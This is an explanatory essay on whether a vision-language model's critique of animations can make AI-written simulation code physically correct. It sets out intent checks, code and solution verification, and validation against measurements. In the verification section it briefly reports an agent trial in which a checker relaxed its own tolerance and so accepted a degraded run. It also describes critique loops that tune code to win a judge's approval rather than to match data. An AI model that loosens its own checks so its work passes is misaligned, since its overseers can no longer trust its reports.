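# Can a vision-language model's critique make simulation code physically correct?

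## What a scientific simulation is, and what it means for one to be correct

A scientific simulation is a computer program that computes how a physical system behaves by solving a mathematical model of it, usually in many small time steps. Engineers run simulations to find the airflow over a wing before building it, or to learn how a reactor would behave in an accident too dangerous to stage. Writing a simulation used to require a person trained in both the physics and the numerical methods. Large language models now write simulation code from a request in ordinary English, often with an animation of the result.

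Someone then has to decide whether the result is right. One proposal gives that job to a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The VLM receives frames from the animation and a question about the physics, and might reply that heat is flowing towards the heater. The code-writing model revises the program, which is run again to produce new frames. This critique loop continues until the VLM accepts the frames or the budget runs out. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) presents a loop of this kind for two-dimensional animations. The question is whether such a loop produces correct physics or only an animation that looks right.

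### From a metal rod to an animation

"Correct" can mean several things for a simulation, and the simple example of heat spreading along a metal rod helps distinguish them. The rod is copper, half a metre long and one centimetre thick. A heater keeps one end 40 degrees above room temperature, and a large metal block keeps the other end at room temperature. The goal is to find how the temperature along the rod changes after the heater is turned on.

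The first step replaces the rod with an equation. *Computational Physics in the Advanced Lab* (2025), which describes a course where students both measure and simulate a heated rod, uses the thermal diffusion equation with a term for heat that escapes through the surface:

$$ s\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = k\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial z^2} - w\,u $$

Here $u$ is how much hotter the rod is than the room at position $z$ and time $t$, $k$ is the thermal conductivity of the metal, $s$ is its heat capacity per unit volume, and $w$ sets how fast heat leaks from the surface. Under this equation, the heat a thin slice of rod gains each second equals the heat that flows in from neighbouring slices minus the heat that leaks away.

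A modeller can already make a mistake here, by dropping the last term or by looking up the conductivity of the wrong material, such as brass. Even the full equation is an approximation, because its last term is proportional to $u$, while radiated heat depends on the fourth power of absolute temperature. According to the course description, the simpler form agrees well with experiment for temperature differences as large as 40 degrees.

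The equation has infinitely many solutions, and it takes an initial condition and boundary conditions to determine a single one. The initial condition is the temperature everywhere at the start (here, room temperature). The boundary conditions specify what happens at the ends. If the request specified a cold block at the far end but the code treats that end as insulated, the end slowly warms up, and the program gives no sign of the mistake.

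A computer cannot store a temperature for every point of a continuous rod, so the program cuts the rod into short cells and time into short steps. This is discretisation. Without surface loss, the simplest rule for updating cell $i$ is

$$ u_i^{\text{new}} = u_i + r\,(u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1}), \qquad r = \frac{k\,\Delta t}{s\,\Delta z^2} $$

where $\Delta z$ is the length of a cell and $\Delta t$ the length of a time step. Suppose a cell is at 30 degrees and both its neighbours are at 20. With $r = 0.25$ the rule gives 25 after one step, which is sensible. With $r = 1$ it gives 10, so the hottest cell has become the coldest, and further steps make the swings larger until the numbers mean nothing. The rule is safe only up to $r = 0.5$. For copper in one-centimetre cells that limits the time step to about 0.43 seconds, and a programmer who picks one second because it is a round number gets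 garbage.

The rod settles in ten to fifteen minutes, so a working program produces a table of roughly a hundred thousand temperatures, fifty for each time step. Small coding errors can make these temperatures less accurate. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, a review of 62 studies, mention off-by-one errors that reduced the precision of seismic data programs. Plotting code then turns each row of the table into a strip of colour, red for hot and blue for cold, and plays the strips in order. If the palette rescales itself in every frame, a cooling rod can look as if its temperature never changes.

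### Four claims, and a fifth

The weakest claim about a simulation program written by a language model is that it runs, meaning that it finishes without an error message and produces output. A program can run and still solve a different problem from the one requested. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on MOOSE, a widely used open-source simulation platform. The study gave 220 requests to three language models and compared each resulting input file with one that an expert had written. Depending on the model, 41 to 60 percent of the files that ran differed from the expert's version in at least one respect, mostly in coefficients and boundary conditions. In a second test, where each model first wrote down the specification it would implement, the figure was 68 percent for the newer GPT-6 Sol and 30 percent for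 GPT-6.1 Terra.

The comparison is literal, so a file that states the same problem in different units counts as a departure. Most departures did affect the answer, though. When Song and colleagues solved a subset of the three models' files, 56 of the 63 files with departures gave answers more than 1 percent off the reference, compared with 6 of the 48 files that had passed every check.

They also show five diffusion problems with one deliberate change in each. In one, a wall that should block the diffusing substance absorbs it. Another lacks its source term, and a third has a uniform material where the request had a varied one. The fourth solves only for the steady state when the request was for the change over time, and the fifth starts from the wrong initial condition. All five runs converge and produce smooth, believable fields.

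The second claim is therefore that the code states the problem someone asked for, and an intent check tests it. Older practice has no separate name for this check. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification broadly, as compliance with requirements and specifications, which would cover it. In the handbook to that standard, NASA (2026) recommends writing every input to a log file and comparing the log with the inputs the user intended, which is close to an intent check. Song and colleagues put the check first, which makes sense when a language model writes the code, because someone who requests code in English can't be sure which problem it states, whereas an engineer who writes a program usually knows.

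The third claim is that the program solves its stated problem accurately. Testing this is called verification, and it requires no measurements of real rods. The program with the one-second time step has the right equation and conditions but fails this test. Detecting less obvious failures requires a known answer, which can be derived mathematically for a few special cases. For example, suppose the rod starts with a temperature profile shaped like a single arch of a sine curve, 100 degrees at its peak, with both ends at room temperature and no surface loss. The arch keeps its shape and shrinks at a known rate. If the rod is divided into ten intervals, then after a hundred steps at $r = 0.25$ the equation gives a peak of 8.48 degrees, while the update rule, followed without any mistake, gives 8.39. The difference is discretisation error, and finer intervals reduce it. A bug-free program should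 therefore print 8.39, and printing 8.48 would suggest a bug.

*ASCEND* (2026), which describes AI agents that carry out scientific computing jobs, uses the two-dimensional version of this case to distinguish coding mistakes from discretisation error. In one trial, a run silently dropped from double to single precision, and the checker at first accepted the run because the checker had relaxed its own tolerance to match.

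A program that passes all of those checks can still be wrong about the rod. *Physics holo.lab learning experience* (2017), an account of a teaching experiment with a heated metal rod, gives the textbook result that, with perfect insulation, the steady temperature falls in a straight line from the hot end to the cold end. A program that solves the insulated equation can reproduce that line to any desired precision, and it puts the middle of the copper rod at 20 degrees above room temperature. But a bare rod loses heat to the air along its length, and with a typical value for that loss, the middle settles near 15 degrees above room temperature. Measuring the rod with a thermometer will reveal this five-degree error, but inspecting the solver won't, because it solves the insulated equation correctly.

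That comparison is validation, which tests the fourth claim, that the problem as stated describes reality well enough. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) write in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* that "verification is primarily a mathematics issue; validation is primarily a physics issue." What counts as "well enough" depends on the use. A five-degree error may not matter in a classroom demonstration but may ruin the design of a cooling system.

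NASA's handbook advises doing verification first, and the rod example shows why. If a program omits surface heat loss and sets the conductivity too low, the first error makes the middle of the rod too warm, while the second slows its warming. At some moment the two errors cancel, and a thermometer reading taken then would match the program's result. Oberkampf and Trucano warn that offsetting errors like these can make a result appear validated.

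"It looks right" is a fifth claim, and none of the other four follows from it. The insulated rod and the leaky rod both appear as a strip that fades from red at one end to blue at the other, with only a slight difference in shade in the middle. A program that solves for the steady state and then fades the picture in produces much the same film. The picture does not guarantee that the simulation ran, since a script can still draw a smooth colour gradient after its solver has crashed. Some errors are visible, such as the wild flicker between red and blue in the rod with the one-second time step. A judge who works from pictures can catch that kind of error, but it is an open question how many others they would miss.

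### Why a running program is weak evidence

Testers can check most software by comparing its output with answers they already know. A function that sorts lists, for example, should turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Software engineers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle. A new simulation usually lacks one because it is written to compute something nobody knows yet, such as the temperature twelve centimetres along the rod after seven minutes. Kanewala and Bieman list this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, among the main obstacles to testing scientific software.

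Checking whether a simulation is correct is especially hard in computational materials science. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) explains that researchers there run calculations to explore new ideas, so they have no expected result to compare against. They can only check statistically, treating a computed property as probably right if it resembles those of known materials in the same class. This check works worst for unusual materials, which may be the ones worth computing.

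Without an oracle, faults can go unnoticed for a long time in code that runs. Kanewala and Bieman describe faults that changed a program's output without crashing it, and published papers that scientists had to retract as a result. They cite a study by Hatton and colleagues in which several geoscience programs gave reasonable but essentially different results. They also report that some scientists believed they needed a new physical model or algorithm, then later found a small fault in the code. Those scientists had looked at wrong output and taken it as a fact about their physics.

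Special cases such as the sine arch make the problem less severe, but they test the solver. A sound solver can still receive the wrong boundary condition in the next request.

Shende and Camburn offer their loop as an answer to this difficulty, which they call the "oracle gap". They argue that a rendered animation is always available as evidence, however the code stores its data, and that a VLM can stand in for the missing oracle by assessing the animation much as a human expert would. The VLM has to catch errors that can look physically plausible. In one of their examples, a language model was asked for a heat-diffusion animation in a single attempt, without the loop. Its code behaved plausibly but solved the steady-state problem instead of showing the requested change over time. They report that the loop's version of the same scenario was correct.

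### Two meanings of "validation"

In their system, the VLM is called the "Physics Validator" and the final output is called a "validated animation". The headline result, an average "physics accuracy" of 91 percent over seven scenarios, is the VLM's own rating, made without any measurement of a physical system.

Oberkampf and Trucano quote the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' definition of validation as testing a program for compliance with specific requirements. A VLM that checks frames against a list of criteria is arguably doing that. Computational scientists use the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' definition, under which validation determines "the degree to which a model is an accurate representation of the real world", and they measure that degree against experimental data. Oberkampf and Trucano expected long-term confusion between the two communities,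 and the same confusion now appears in papers on AI-written simulations. The two ideas need separate words: "validation" for comparison with measurements, and "acceptance" for approval by a judge that has seen only the picture.

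## Verification: showing that the equations are solved correctly

Computational scientists sometimes test a program by asking an expert whether its output looks correct. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, ranks this as the least rigorous of four tests. In increasing order of rigor, the other three check whether the error against a known answer is small enough, whether the error shrinks as the cells and time steps get smaller, and whether it shrinks at the rate the method's theory predicts. A VLM that judges an animation takes the expert's place, so even a very good VLM is performing the least rigorous test.

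Code verification checks the program for mistakes that spoil the numerical method, while solution verification estimates the numerical error in one particular run. Developers can verify a program once for a given set of options, but users have to estimate the error again for every substantially new problem, because even a flawless program gives poor answers on coarse cells. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, complains that buyers of commercial software often expect a "really good code" to make error estimation unnecessary, and that salespeople sometimes encourage that belief.

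### The rate at which error shrinks

For a sound method and small enough cells, the discretisation error follows a simple rule:

$$ E \approx C\,h^{p} $$

Here $h$ is the cell size, $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem, and $p$ is the order of accuracy. Halving $h$ cuts the error to a half if $p$ is 1, a quarter if $p$ is 2, and an eighth if $p$ is 3.

Roy derives the theoretical order of the copper rod's update rule by expanding each temperature as a Taylor series, and finds that one part of the error is proportional to the time step and another to the square of the cell size. If $r$ stays at 0.25, halving the cell size also cuts the time step to a quarter, so both parts should fall by a factor of four.

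With ten intervals, the computed peak of the sine arch was 0.0862 degrees below the exact one. With twenty intervals, which need four hundred steps to reach the same moment, the difference was 0.0215 degrees. The error fell by a factor of four, so the observed order is 2, which matches the theoretical order.

This test can catch a mistake that barely changes the answer, because the mistake can still change the rate. In a commercial groundwater program that Roache describes, a less accurate formula in one corner cell reduced the whole calculation to first order. In another groundwater program, a cruder formula for one quantity along one boundary had the same effect.

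### Choosing the answer first

Exact solutions like the sine arch are rare, and they often leave part of the program untested. The arch has no surface loss, so a sign error in the loss term would go unnoticed. Roy gives a similar example from fluid flow. When fluid flows between two parallel plates, one of which is moving, its velocity varies linearly across the gap. The viscous term depends on the curvature of the velocity profile, which is zero, so the comparison doesn't test that term.

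The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by having the tester pick an answer first and then work out which problem it solves. Roy lists six steps, and the rod problem is simple enough to show all of them.

The tester first fixes the equation, here the rod equation with surface loss, and then chooses a smooth formula for the temperature, such as

$$ u^{*}(z,t) = A\,e^{t/\tau}\cos(z/\ell) $$

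where $A$, $\tau$ and $\ell$ are constants of the tester's choice. No real rod behaves like this, since the pattern would grow hotter forever. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, report that some analysts therefore dismiss such tests as irrelevant. They call this a fallacy, because verification concerns only the mathematics and the coding.

The third step inserts the formula into the equation. The two sides don't match, and the leftover is

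$$ Q = s\,\frac{\partial u^{*}}{\partial t} - k\,\frac{\partial^2 u^{*}}{\partial z^2} + w\,u^{*} = \left(\frac{s}{\tau} + \frac{k}{\ell^2} + w\right)u^{*} $$

The tester adds $Q$ to the right-hand side of the equation as a source term, which represents heat generated inside the metal. The chosen formula is then the exact solution of the modified equation, and it also supplies the starting temperatures and the temperatures at both ends. In the fourth step, the tester runs the program with $Q$ included on several grids. The last two steps are to measure the error over the whole rod on each grid and compare the observed order with the theoretical one.

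Different mistakes affect the observed order differently. If the program omits surface loss, it solves a different equation, so the error levels off at a fixed size as the cells shrink, and the observed order is zero. If the program applies the end temperature half a cell away from the right place, the displacement shrinks with the cells, so the answer still converges, but the order drops from 2 to 1.

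Roy reports a full-scale use of the method on two flow programs, Premo and Wind, which solved the equations for a frictionless gas. Both ran on five grids, from 9 by 9 to 129 by 129 points, and their errors fell at about the second-order rate that theory predicted.

Roache and Steinberg introduced the method in 1984 to test machine-written code, about 1,800 dense lines of Fortran generated by a symbolic algebra system. Roache says that checking the program by reading it would have been impossible, but that the grid tests verified it convincingly. In his view, reading source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for verification, and a tester should treat the program as a black box.

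The method has limits. Salari and Knupp claim in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that it can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, which excludes mistakes that only make a program slow or prone to crashing. The tester must also be able to add source terms to the program. Roy describes solutions with shocks or abrupt material boundaries as an open research problem. A carelessly chosen test can also miss some faults. Roache mentions programs that mistakenly store a parameter as a whole number and give correct results as long as the tester uses whole numbers.

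Experts disagree about whether code verification can be completed. Roache thinks a developer can and should complete it, much as a mathematician completes a proof. In their 2002 review, Oberkampf and Trucano compare it to building a legal case, in which evidence accumulates but never provides certainty. On either view, a changed program needs new tests. This makes verification harder in a critique loop, which may change the program in every round. Verification is easier when a language model only writes input files for an established solver, because the solver's earlier tests still apply to the options they covered.

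### Estimating the error without knowing the answer

Even without a known answer, results on three grids are usually enough to estimate the error. Suppose a program computes a temperature, scaled so that its values lie near 1, and halves the cell size twice. It gets 0.84, then 0.96, then 0.99. The first refinement changed the answer by 0.12 and the second by 0.03. If the error follows the rule $C h^p$, successive changes shrink by a factor of $2^p$, so

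$$ 2^{p} = \frac{0.96 - 0.84}{0.99 - 0.96} = 4, \qquad p = 2. $$

If the pattern continues, the next change will be a quarter of 0.03, the one after that a quarter of that, and so on. All the remaining changes add up to 0.01, which gives an estimate for infinitely small cells:

$$ f \approx 0.99 + \frac{0.99 - 0.96}{2^{2} - 1} = 1.00 $$

This is Richardson extrapolation. Roy notes that Richardson used it to improve the calculated stresses in a masonry dam by combining two solutions worked out by hand.

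The estimate could be off in either direction, so Roache proposed reporting a wider band, the grid convergence index (GCI). It divides the relative change between the two finest results by $2^p - 1$ and multiplies by a safety factor:

$$ \text{GCI} = 1.25 \times \frac{|0.99 - 0.96|}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{2^{2} - 1} \approx 1.3\% $$

A safety factor of 1 would give a band with about an even chance of containing the true answer. Roache recommends 1.25 for careful studies with three or more grids, and 3 when there are only two grids and the analyst has to assume the order of convergence.

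The division by $2^p - 1$ matters because the raw change between two grids can be larger or smaller than the error. In one of Roy's examples, two solutions differ by 5 percent. The estimated error is 0.71 percent if the method is third-order and the cells are halved, but 9.1 percent if the method is first-order and the cells are only 1.5 times smaller.

Suppose a second program should also be second-order but contains a coding mistake. It gets 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99 on the same three grids.

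| Program | Coarse | Medium | Fine | Observed order | Extrapolated value | GCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.3% |
| Faulty | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.3% |

The faulty program's order is 1 instead of the theoretical 2, so it contains a mistake, even though its error is smaller than the sound program's on the coarse and medium grids and the same on the fine grid. The GCI is also the same for both programs because it accounts for the slower convergence. Nobody can yet say how much error the mistake would cause in another problem. To reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.001, the faulty program needs cells ten times smaller, while the sound one needs cells about three times smaller. An analyst who ran only the two finest grids of the faulty program and assumed second order would estimate the remaining error at about 0.003, a third of its actual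 size.

Animations of the two programs' finest runs would show this temperature in the same colour. The programs can be told apart by how the answer changes from one run to the next, but a single animation shows only one run. A loop could render all three grids for the judge, but the judge would then be comparing shades of colour to find differences of one or two percent that are already in the output files as numbers.

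In real studies, the observed order of convergence can fall short of the theoretical order. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from a US government partnership that develops flow-simulation software, uses a supersonic engine inlet as an example. The quantity of interest is pressure recovery, the fraction of the incoming pressure that the inlet preserves. Three grids gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050, which implies an order of 1.79, an extrapolated value of 0.97130 and a grid convergence index (GCI) of 0.10 percent. The theoretical order was 2, and the tutorial attributes the shortfall to uneven cells, shocks, turbulence modelling and perhaps other causes.

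A low observed order doesn't always mean a bug. In their 2007 report, Oberkampf and Trucano list nine possible reasons for one, including grids too coarse for the error rule to hold, sudden changes in cell size, and boundary conditions that specify too much. Testing with a manufactured solution rules out several of these reasons, because the tester can choose a solution without shocks and use a uniform grid. This is a good reason to verify the program before estimating the error of a real run.

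The calculation also depends on cells small enough for the rule $C h^p$ to hold. Roy warns that when the cells are far too large, no safety factor is sure to be big enough. Roache points out that even the lift and drag of the same wing converge at different rates, so analysts must also check each quantity separately.

### Checking what should stay constant

Another test takes less computation because it needs only one run. It checks that certain physical totals do not change without a cause. If the rod's ends and surface are perfectly insulated, its total heat must stay the same; otherwise, any change must equal the heat that entered minus the heat that left. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Solution Consistency* notes that the flow through a closed duct should likewise be the same along its whole length. A program that fails such a check has a fault or has not finished its calculation.

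Passing the conservation check is much weaker evidence. If five neighbouring cells in the insulated rod start at 20, 20, 30, 20 and 20 degrees, one step of the update rule with the unstable value $r = 1$ changes them to 20, 30, 10, 30 and 20. The total is 110 both times. The temperatures will swing further with every step, but the total heat will stay correct apart from rounding. The rule moves heat between cells without losing any, so it conserves heat on any grid, with any time step and with the properties of the wrong metal.

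Roache suggests monitoring a quantity that the method does not automatically conserve, such as kinetic energy in fluid flow, which balances only approximately on a finite grid. The imbalance should approach zero as the cells shrink, and because the analyst knows that limit in advance, two grids are enough to find the order of convergence instead of three. But engineers rarely care about the imbalance itself. They first need a full refinement study to establish how it relates to the error in lift, or in whatever else they want to know.

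Oberkampf and Trucano describe another check, in which half of a symmetric problem is solved with a mirror condition at the middle, and then the whole problem is solved without that condition. The two answers should match. This test would also miss a coding mistake that affects both halves in the same way.

### Two meanings of "converged"

When a solver prints "converged", the message usually refers to iterative convergence rather than grid convergence. The rod's update rule computes each new temperature directly, but many programs have to solve thousands of linked equations at once, and they do this by starting from a guess and correcting it repeatedly. Iterative convergence means that the corrections have brought the numbers close to the exact solution of the discretised equations on that one grid. Grid convergence means that the solution approaches that of the original equation as the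 cells shrink. A run on ten cells can reach perfect iterative convergence and still have a large discretisation error. The five altered diffusion problems of Song and colleagues converged only iteratively.

Even iterative convergence is easy to misjudge. Many programs stop when the numbers change very little between passes. But if each pass removes only 1 percent of the remaining error, the temperature is still about one degree off when the change per pass has fallen to 0.01 degrees. Roy recommends checking the residual instead, which is what remains when the analyst puts the current numbers back into the discretised equations. Oberkampf and Trucano suggest iterating until the residual has dropped by five or six orders of magnitude.

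Iterative convergence has to come before any grid study, because unfinished iteration distorts the differences between solutions on different grids. Roy's rule of thumb is that iteration and rounding errors should each be at least a hundred times smaller than the discretisation error.

### What professional standards ask for

The *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), lists four main sources of error: cells that are too large, time steps that are too long, iteration that stops too early, and programming mistakes. It describes systematic refinement of the grid and time step as the most important activity in verification testing. The guide is advisory, like all AIAA guides, recommended practices and standards, and AIAA says it is not for certifying programs.

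AIAA's more specific *Code Verification in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2021) followed, a recommended practice for developers, users, managers and anyone else who makes decisions based on the results. AIAA is now preparing a full international standard, according to NAFEMS's conference presentation *The New AIAA Standard For Code Verification Of CFD* (2025). The presenters stressed the observed order of accuracy and believed the standard would be the first for code verification in any field of engineering simulation.

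The *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) covers both code verification and solution verification. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which published the standard, reaffirmed it in 2021. According to ASME (2026), its wider family of standards now extends to medical devices and advanced manufacturing, and is meant to support regulatory decisions as well as design.

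Some of the pressure to follow this advice comes from journals. ASME and AIAA have editorial policies on numerical accuracy, and Roache says that authors often do two-grid studies reluctantly, because editors insist.

Commercial software has not always met the same standard. In 2007 Oberkampf and Trucano found that two leading structural analysis packages each had roughly 270 documented verification tests, but that nearly all of these were meant to show "engineering accuracy" and did not measure numerical error carefully. They found no comparable set of tests for the commercial flow programs they examined. They also cite a study by Abanto and colleagues in which three such programs did poorly on relatively simple verification problems.

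## Validation: testing the equations against measurements, and why pictures were not enough

Validation begins with the intended use, which determines what number to compare with reality and how large a difference is acceptable. The US National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* calls that number the quantity of interest, and defines validation as assessing whether its real value lies within a tolerance of the model's prediction. Suppose a teacher can accept an error of six degrees in the temperature at the middle of the copper rod, but an engineer can accept only one.

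Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, prefer to leave the tolerance out of the definition of validation. They use validation to measure the disagreement between simulation and measurement, and decide separately whether it is small enough. Either definition requires measurements of the real system.

### An experiment designed for the program

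Oberkampf and colleagues argue that in a validation experiment "the code is the customer", unlike in most experiments, which explore a phenomenon, supply data for building a model, or test whether hardware works. The analyst runs the program first and uses its output to decide where to put the instruments. On the rod, a thermometer close to either end would be nearly useless, because the heater and the metal block fix the temperatures there, so the insulated and leaky models predict the same values. The two models differ most near the middle.

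The experimenters also measure everything the program needs as input, such as the rod's diameter, the conductivity of its alloy and the temperature of the room. Older published experiments often leave some of these out. According to *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2000), analysts then fill the gaps with plausible values, perhaps from an engineering handbook. An analyst who already knows the result can easily pick the plausible value that matches it. *Validation* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2012) recommends a blind comparison, in which the experimenters hand over the inputs but not the results.

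The measurements must also be independent of the program. In shock-wave experiments, researchers sometimes record density, pressure and velocity, then use a code to calculate a temperature they could not measure. Oberkampf and colleagues accept this for scientific discovery but not for validating temperature predictions, because it would only compare one calculation with another.

A whole aircraft or missile is usually too complicated for an experiment this careful, so engineers divide the system into tiers. For a hypersonic cruise missile, the tiers run from the complete missile down to its thermal protection, then to special test pieces that combine two or three physical effects, and finally to problems with a single effect, such as heat conduction. Good data are easiest to get for the single-effect problems, but if the effects interact strongly, success there is weaker evidence that the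 equations hold for the whole missile.

### From thermometer readings to a verdict

Oberkampf and Barone, in *Measures of agreement between computation and experiment*, base their validation metric on confidence intervals. Suppose students set up the rod five times, let it settle each time, and read 14.6, 15.3, 15.1, 14.5 and 15.5 degrees above room temperature at the middle. The average is 15.0. The estimated error of a model is its prediction $y_m$ minus the average reading $\bar{y}_e$:

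$$ \tilde{E} = y_m - \bar{y}_e $$

An average of five readings is itself uncertain, so the metric gives a range for the true error $E$:

$$ \tilde{E} - t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \;<\; E \;<\; \tilde{E} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} $$

$n$ is the number of readings, $s$ is their standard deviation (a measure of scatter), and $t$ is a factor from statistical tables that depends on $n$ and the desired confidence. For these readings, $s$ is 0.44 degrees and $t$ is 2.78 for 95 percent confidence, so the margin is 0.54 degrees either way.

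| Model | Prediction | Estimated error | 95% interval for the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated rod | 20.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Rod with surface loss | 15.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.6 |

The insulated model is good enough for the teacher, since even an error of 5.5 degrees is within the six-degree tolerance, but not for the engineer. The model with surface loss suits both. If the engineer needed accuracy to within half a degree, the interval would extend beyond the tolerance, and five readings would not be enough to decide whether the model was adequate. The formula doesn't contain the tolerance, so, as *A General Model Validation and Testing Tool* (2019) points out, a metric of this type leaves users free to define agreement for themselves.

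The margin depends heavily on the number of readings. With only two readings and the same scatter, $t$ rises to 12.7 and the margin grows to 3.9 degrees. With one reading, there is no scatter from which to compute a margin. But if the thermometer always reads half a degree too high, taking more readings with it won't reveal the error. To find systematic errors like this, experimenters can repeat the work at another facility with different equipment.

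The model's error at one position is also a poor guide to its error along the rest of the rod. Suppose the readings average 25.5, 15.0 and 7.0 degrees at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along. The insulated model predicts 30, 20 and 10, so its errors are 18, 33 and 43 percent of the readings, or 31 percent on average. Oberkampf and Barone's approach includes an average error over the tested range. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) adds that it is unclear how to compute this average for a model with several outputs when the tests cover only scattered combinations of conditions.

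The metric is also limited because it compares only averages. If the middle of a rod in a draughty workshop settles at 12, 14, 16 and 18 degrees on four different days, a model that always predicts 15 has an estimated error of zero, even though it was wrong every day. Roy and Oberkampf describe an alternative, the area metric, which compares the whole spread of predictions with that of the measurements. In this example, it gives an error of 2 degrees.

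All of these numbers apply to tested conditions. Roy and Oberkampf illustrate the problem of predicting beyond such conditions with a hypothetical rocket nozzle whose model is off by 23 to 29 newtons of thrust at pressures from 1 to 3 megapascals. A user who needs the thrust at 6 megapascals has to extend the trend in the error, which gives 35.6 newtons, and then add 9.7 newtons because the trend is uncertain. The total allowance for model error is 45.3 newtons, well above any error found in the tests.

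### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Verification comes before validation because errors can cancel, as the two mistakes in the rod program did. Oberkampf and colleagues hold that an analyst cannot draw any conclusion about validation without an estimate of the grid error. A large estimate is not much better, because the prediction and the data can then differ widely and still count as agreeing.

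In *Validation in Fusion Research*, Terry, Greenwald and colleagues (2008) describe a plasma turbulence code that matched the measured flux out of the plasma better than it matched the density fluctuations that help produce that flux. They presume that errors partly cancelled when the code combined several quantities to calculate the flux.

Some measurements are too easy to match. Physicists have long compared their models with the spectrum of plasma fluctuations, which shows how strong the fluctuations are at each length scale. A fairly simple theory agreed well with such data in 1976, as did a more sophisticated theory a decade later and a far more advanced computer code in 2006. The second theory nevertheless failed to match other aspects of the fluctuations. A good match with the spectrum therefore does little to show which physics is right, and Terry and colleagues advise comparing several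 different quantities.

Tuning can also make a wrong model agree with a measurement. Someone who wrongly believes the rod is insulated might blame the five-degree error on poor contact with the heater and lower the hot end in the model from 40 degrees to 30. The model then predicts exactly 15.0 degrees at the middle, and by the confidence-interval metric it beats the model with the correct physics. But a quarter of the way along, it predicts 22.5 degrees where the thermometer reads 25.5.

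Adjusting a model to fit data, called calibration, is a normal part of building models. But Roy and Oberkampf point out that the adjusted model's accuracy still needs testing against new data. For the rod, the students could fit the surface loss to the readings at the middle, then predict the temperatures elsewhere before looking at those thermometers.

*Validation and Uncertainty Quantification for Wall Boiling Closure Relations in Multiphase-CFD Solver* (Liu and Dinh, 2018) shows how misleading tuning can be. Liu and Dinh's program simulates boiling in a heated vertical channel. It cannot follow individual bubbles, so it relies on empirical formulas with adjustable constants, one of which sets the size at which bubbles leave the wall. They fitted three constants to measurements at six heating rates.

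When Liu and Dinh fitted the constants to each heating rate separately, the program reproduced the data well. It even captured how the heat taken up by cool liquid rushing in behind departing bubbles first rises with the heating rate and then falls. When they fitted all six rates together, the program still predicted the wall temperature satisfactorily but missed that rise and fall. No single set of constants worked over the whole range. Liu and Dinh warn that constants tuned to one case may not reproduce measurements under other conditions.

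A critique loop has a similar weakness. It revises the program until the judge accepts it, so the acceptance comes from tuning the program to the judge's assessment rather than to measured data.

### The viewgraph norm

Researchers would show colour images of an experiment and a computation side by side, and the audience would judge by eye whether they matched. The field mockingly calls this the "viewgraph norm", after the transparent sheets used on overhead projectors. A norm in mathematics reduces a difference to a single number, which a comparison by eye does not produce.

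In 2000, Oberkampf and Trucano described the standard procedure in fluid dynamics as only slightly better. Analysts plotted computation and experiment on one graph and declared the computation validated if the two "generally agreed". Such plots seldom stated the numerical error or the measurement uncertainty, and nothing on them defined good agreement. Analysts sometimes declared an entire program validated from a few favourable plots. Oberkampf and Trucano called this a fallacy and blamed marketing and competition for such claims.

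Three years later, Oberkampf and colleagues ranked six kinds of comparison and put the viewgraph norm lowest. They allowed that side-by-side colour pictures may give an intuitive feeling of confidence, but said that nobody can seriously base a quantitative claim on them. The second kind is a graph of predictions and data points. The next three add, in turn, error bars for the experiment, an estimate of numerical error, and repeated computations that reflect uncertain inputs. In the highest kind, the analyst plots the difference between computation and experiment together with its uncertainty.

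Rider (2014) reproduces a list of "deadly sins" of verification and validation from a 2001 workshop of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Gluttony is making only a qualitative comparison ("e.g., the viewgraph norm!"), sloth is using only one mesh, and pride is showing only the results that make the code look good.

Researchers continued to rely on qualitative comparisons after the practice was criticized. Terry and colleagues found in 2008 that fusion researchers typically ended a comparison with a phrase such as "pretty good agreement", and knew of no work in their field that met other fields' requirements for validation. *Vvuq Metrics and Applications to Improve Your Research*, a conference abstract about a forthcoming standard for validation metrics, aims to end the use of "The data looks similar" in engineering research.

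*Image Analysis* (Aida, 2021), a short report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, connects this history to AI. Aida wanted a way to score how closely a computed image resembles an experimental one. Aida writes that using AI for this would be much like asking an expert for an opinion, and "could be seen as an artificial version of the viewgraph norm". Aida preferred simple formulas because their results are easier to trace. The report tests three of them by altering a grey picture in known ways and scoring each altered version against the original.

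The formulas also gave misleading scores. When Aida replaced a fifth of the pixels with random values, the correlation with the original fell to 0.72, and a score called structural similarity, which takes contrast into account, fell to 0.10. Brightening every pixel by 20 percent made them all wrong but left the two scores at 1.00 and 0.97. If brightness stood for temperature, a simulation that ran 20 percent too hot everywhere would have a perfect correlation with the experiment. In another test, all three formulas gave a better score to a picture with text printed across it than to one with 3 percent of its pixels scrambled. Aida concluded that expert judgement is still relevant.

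### What a visual judge compares the picture with

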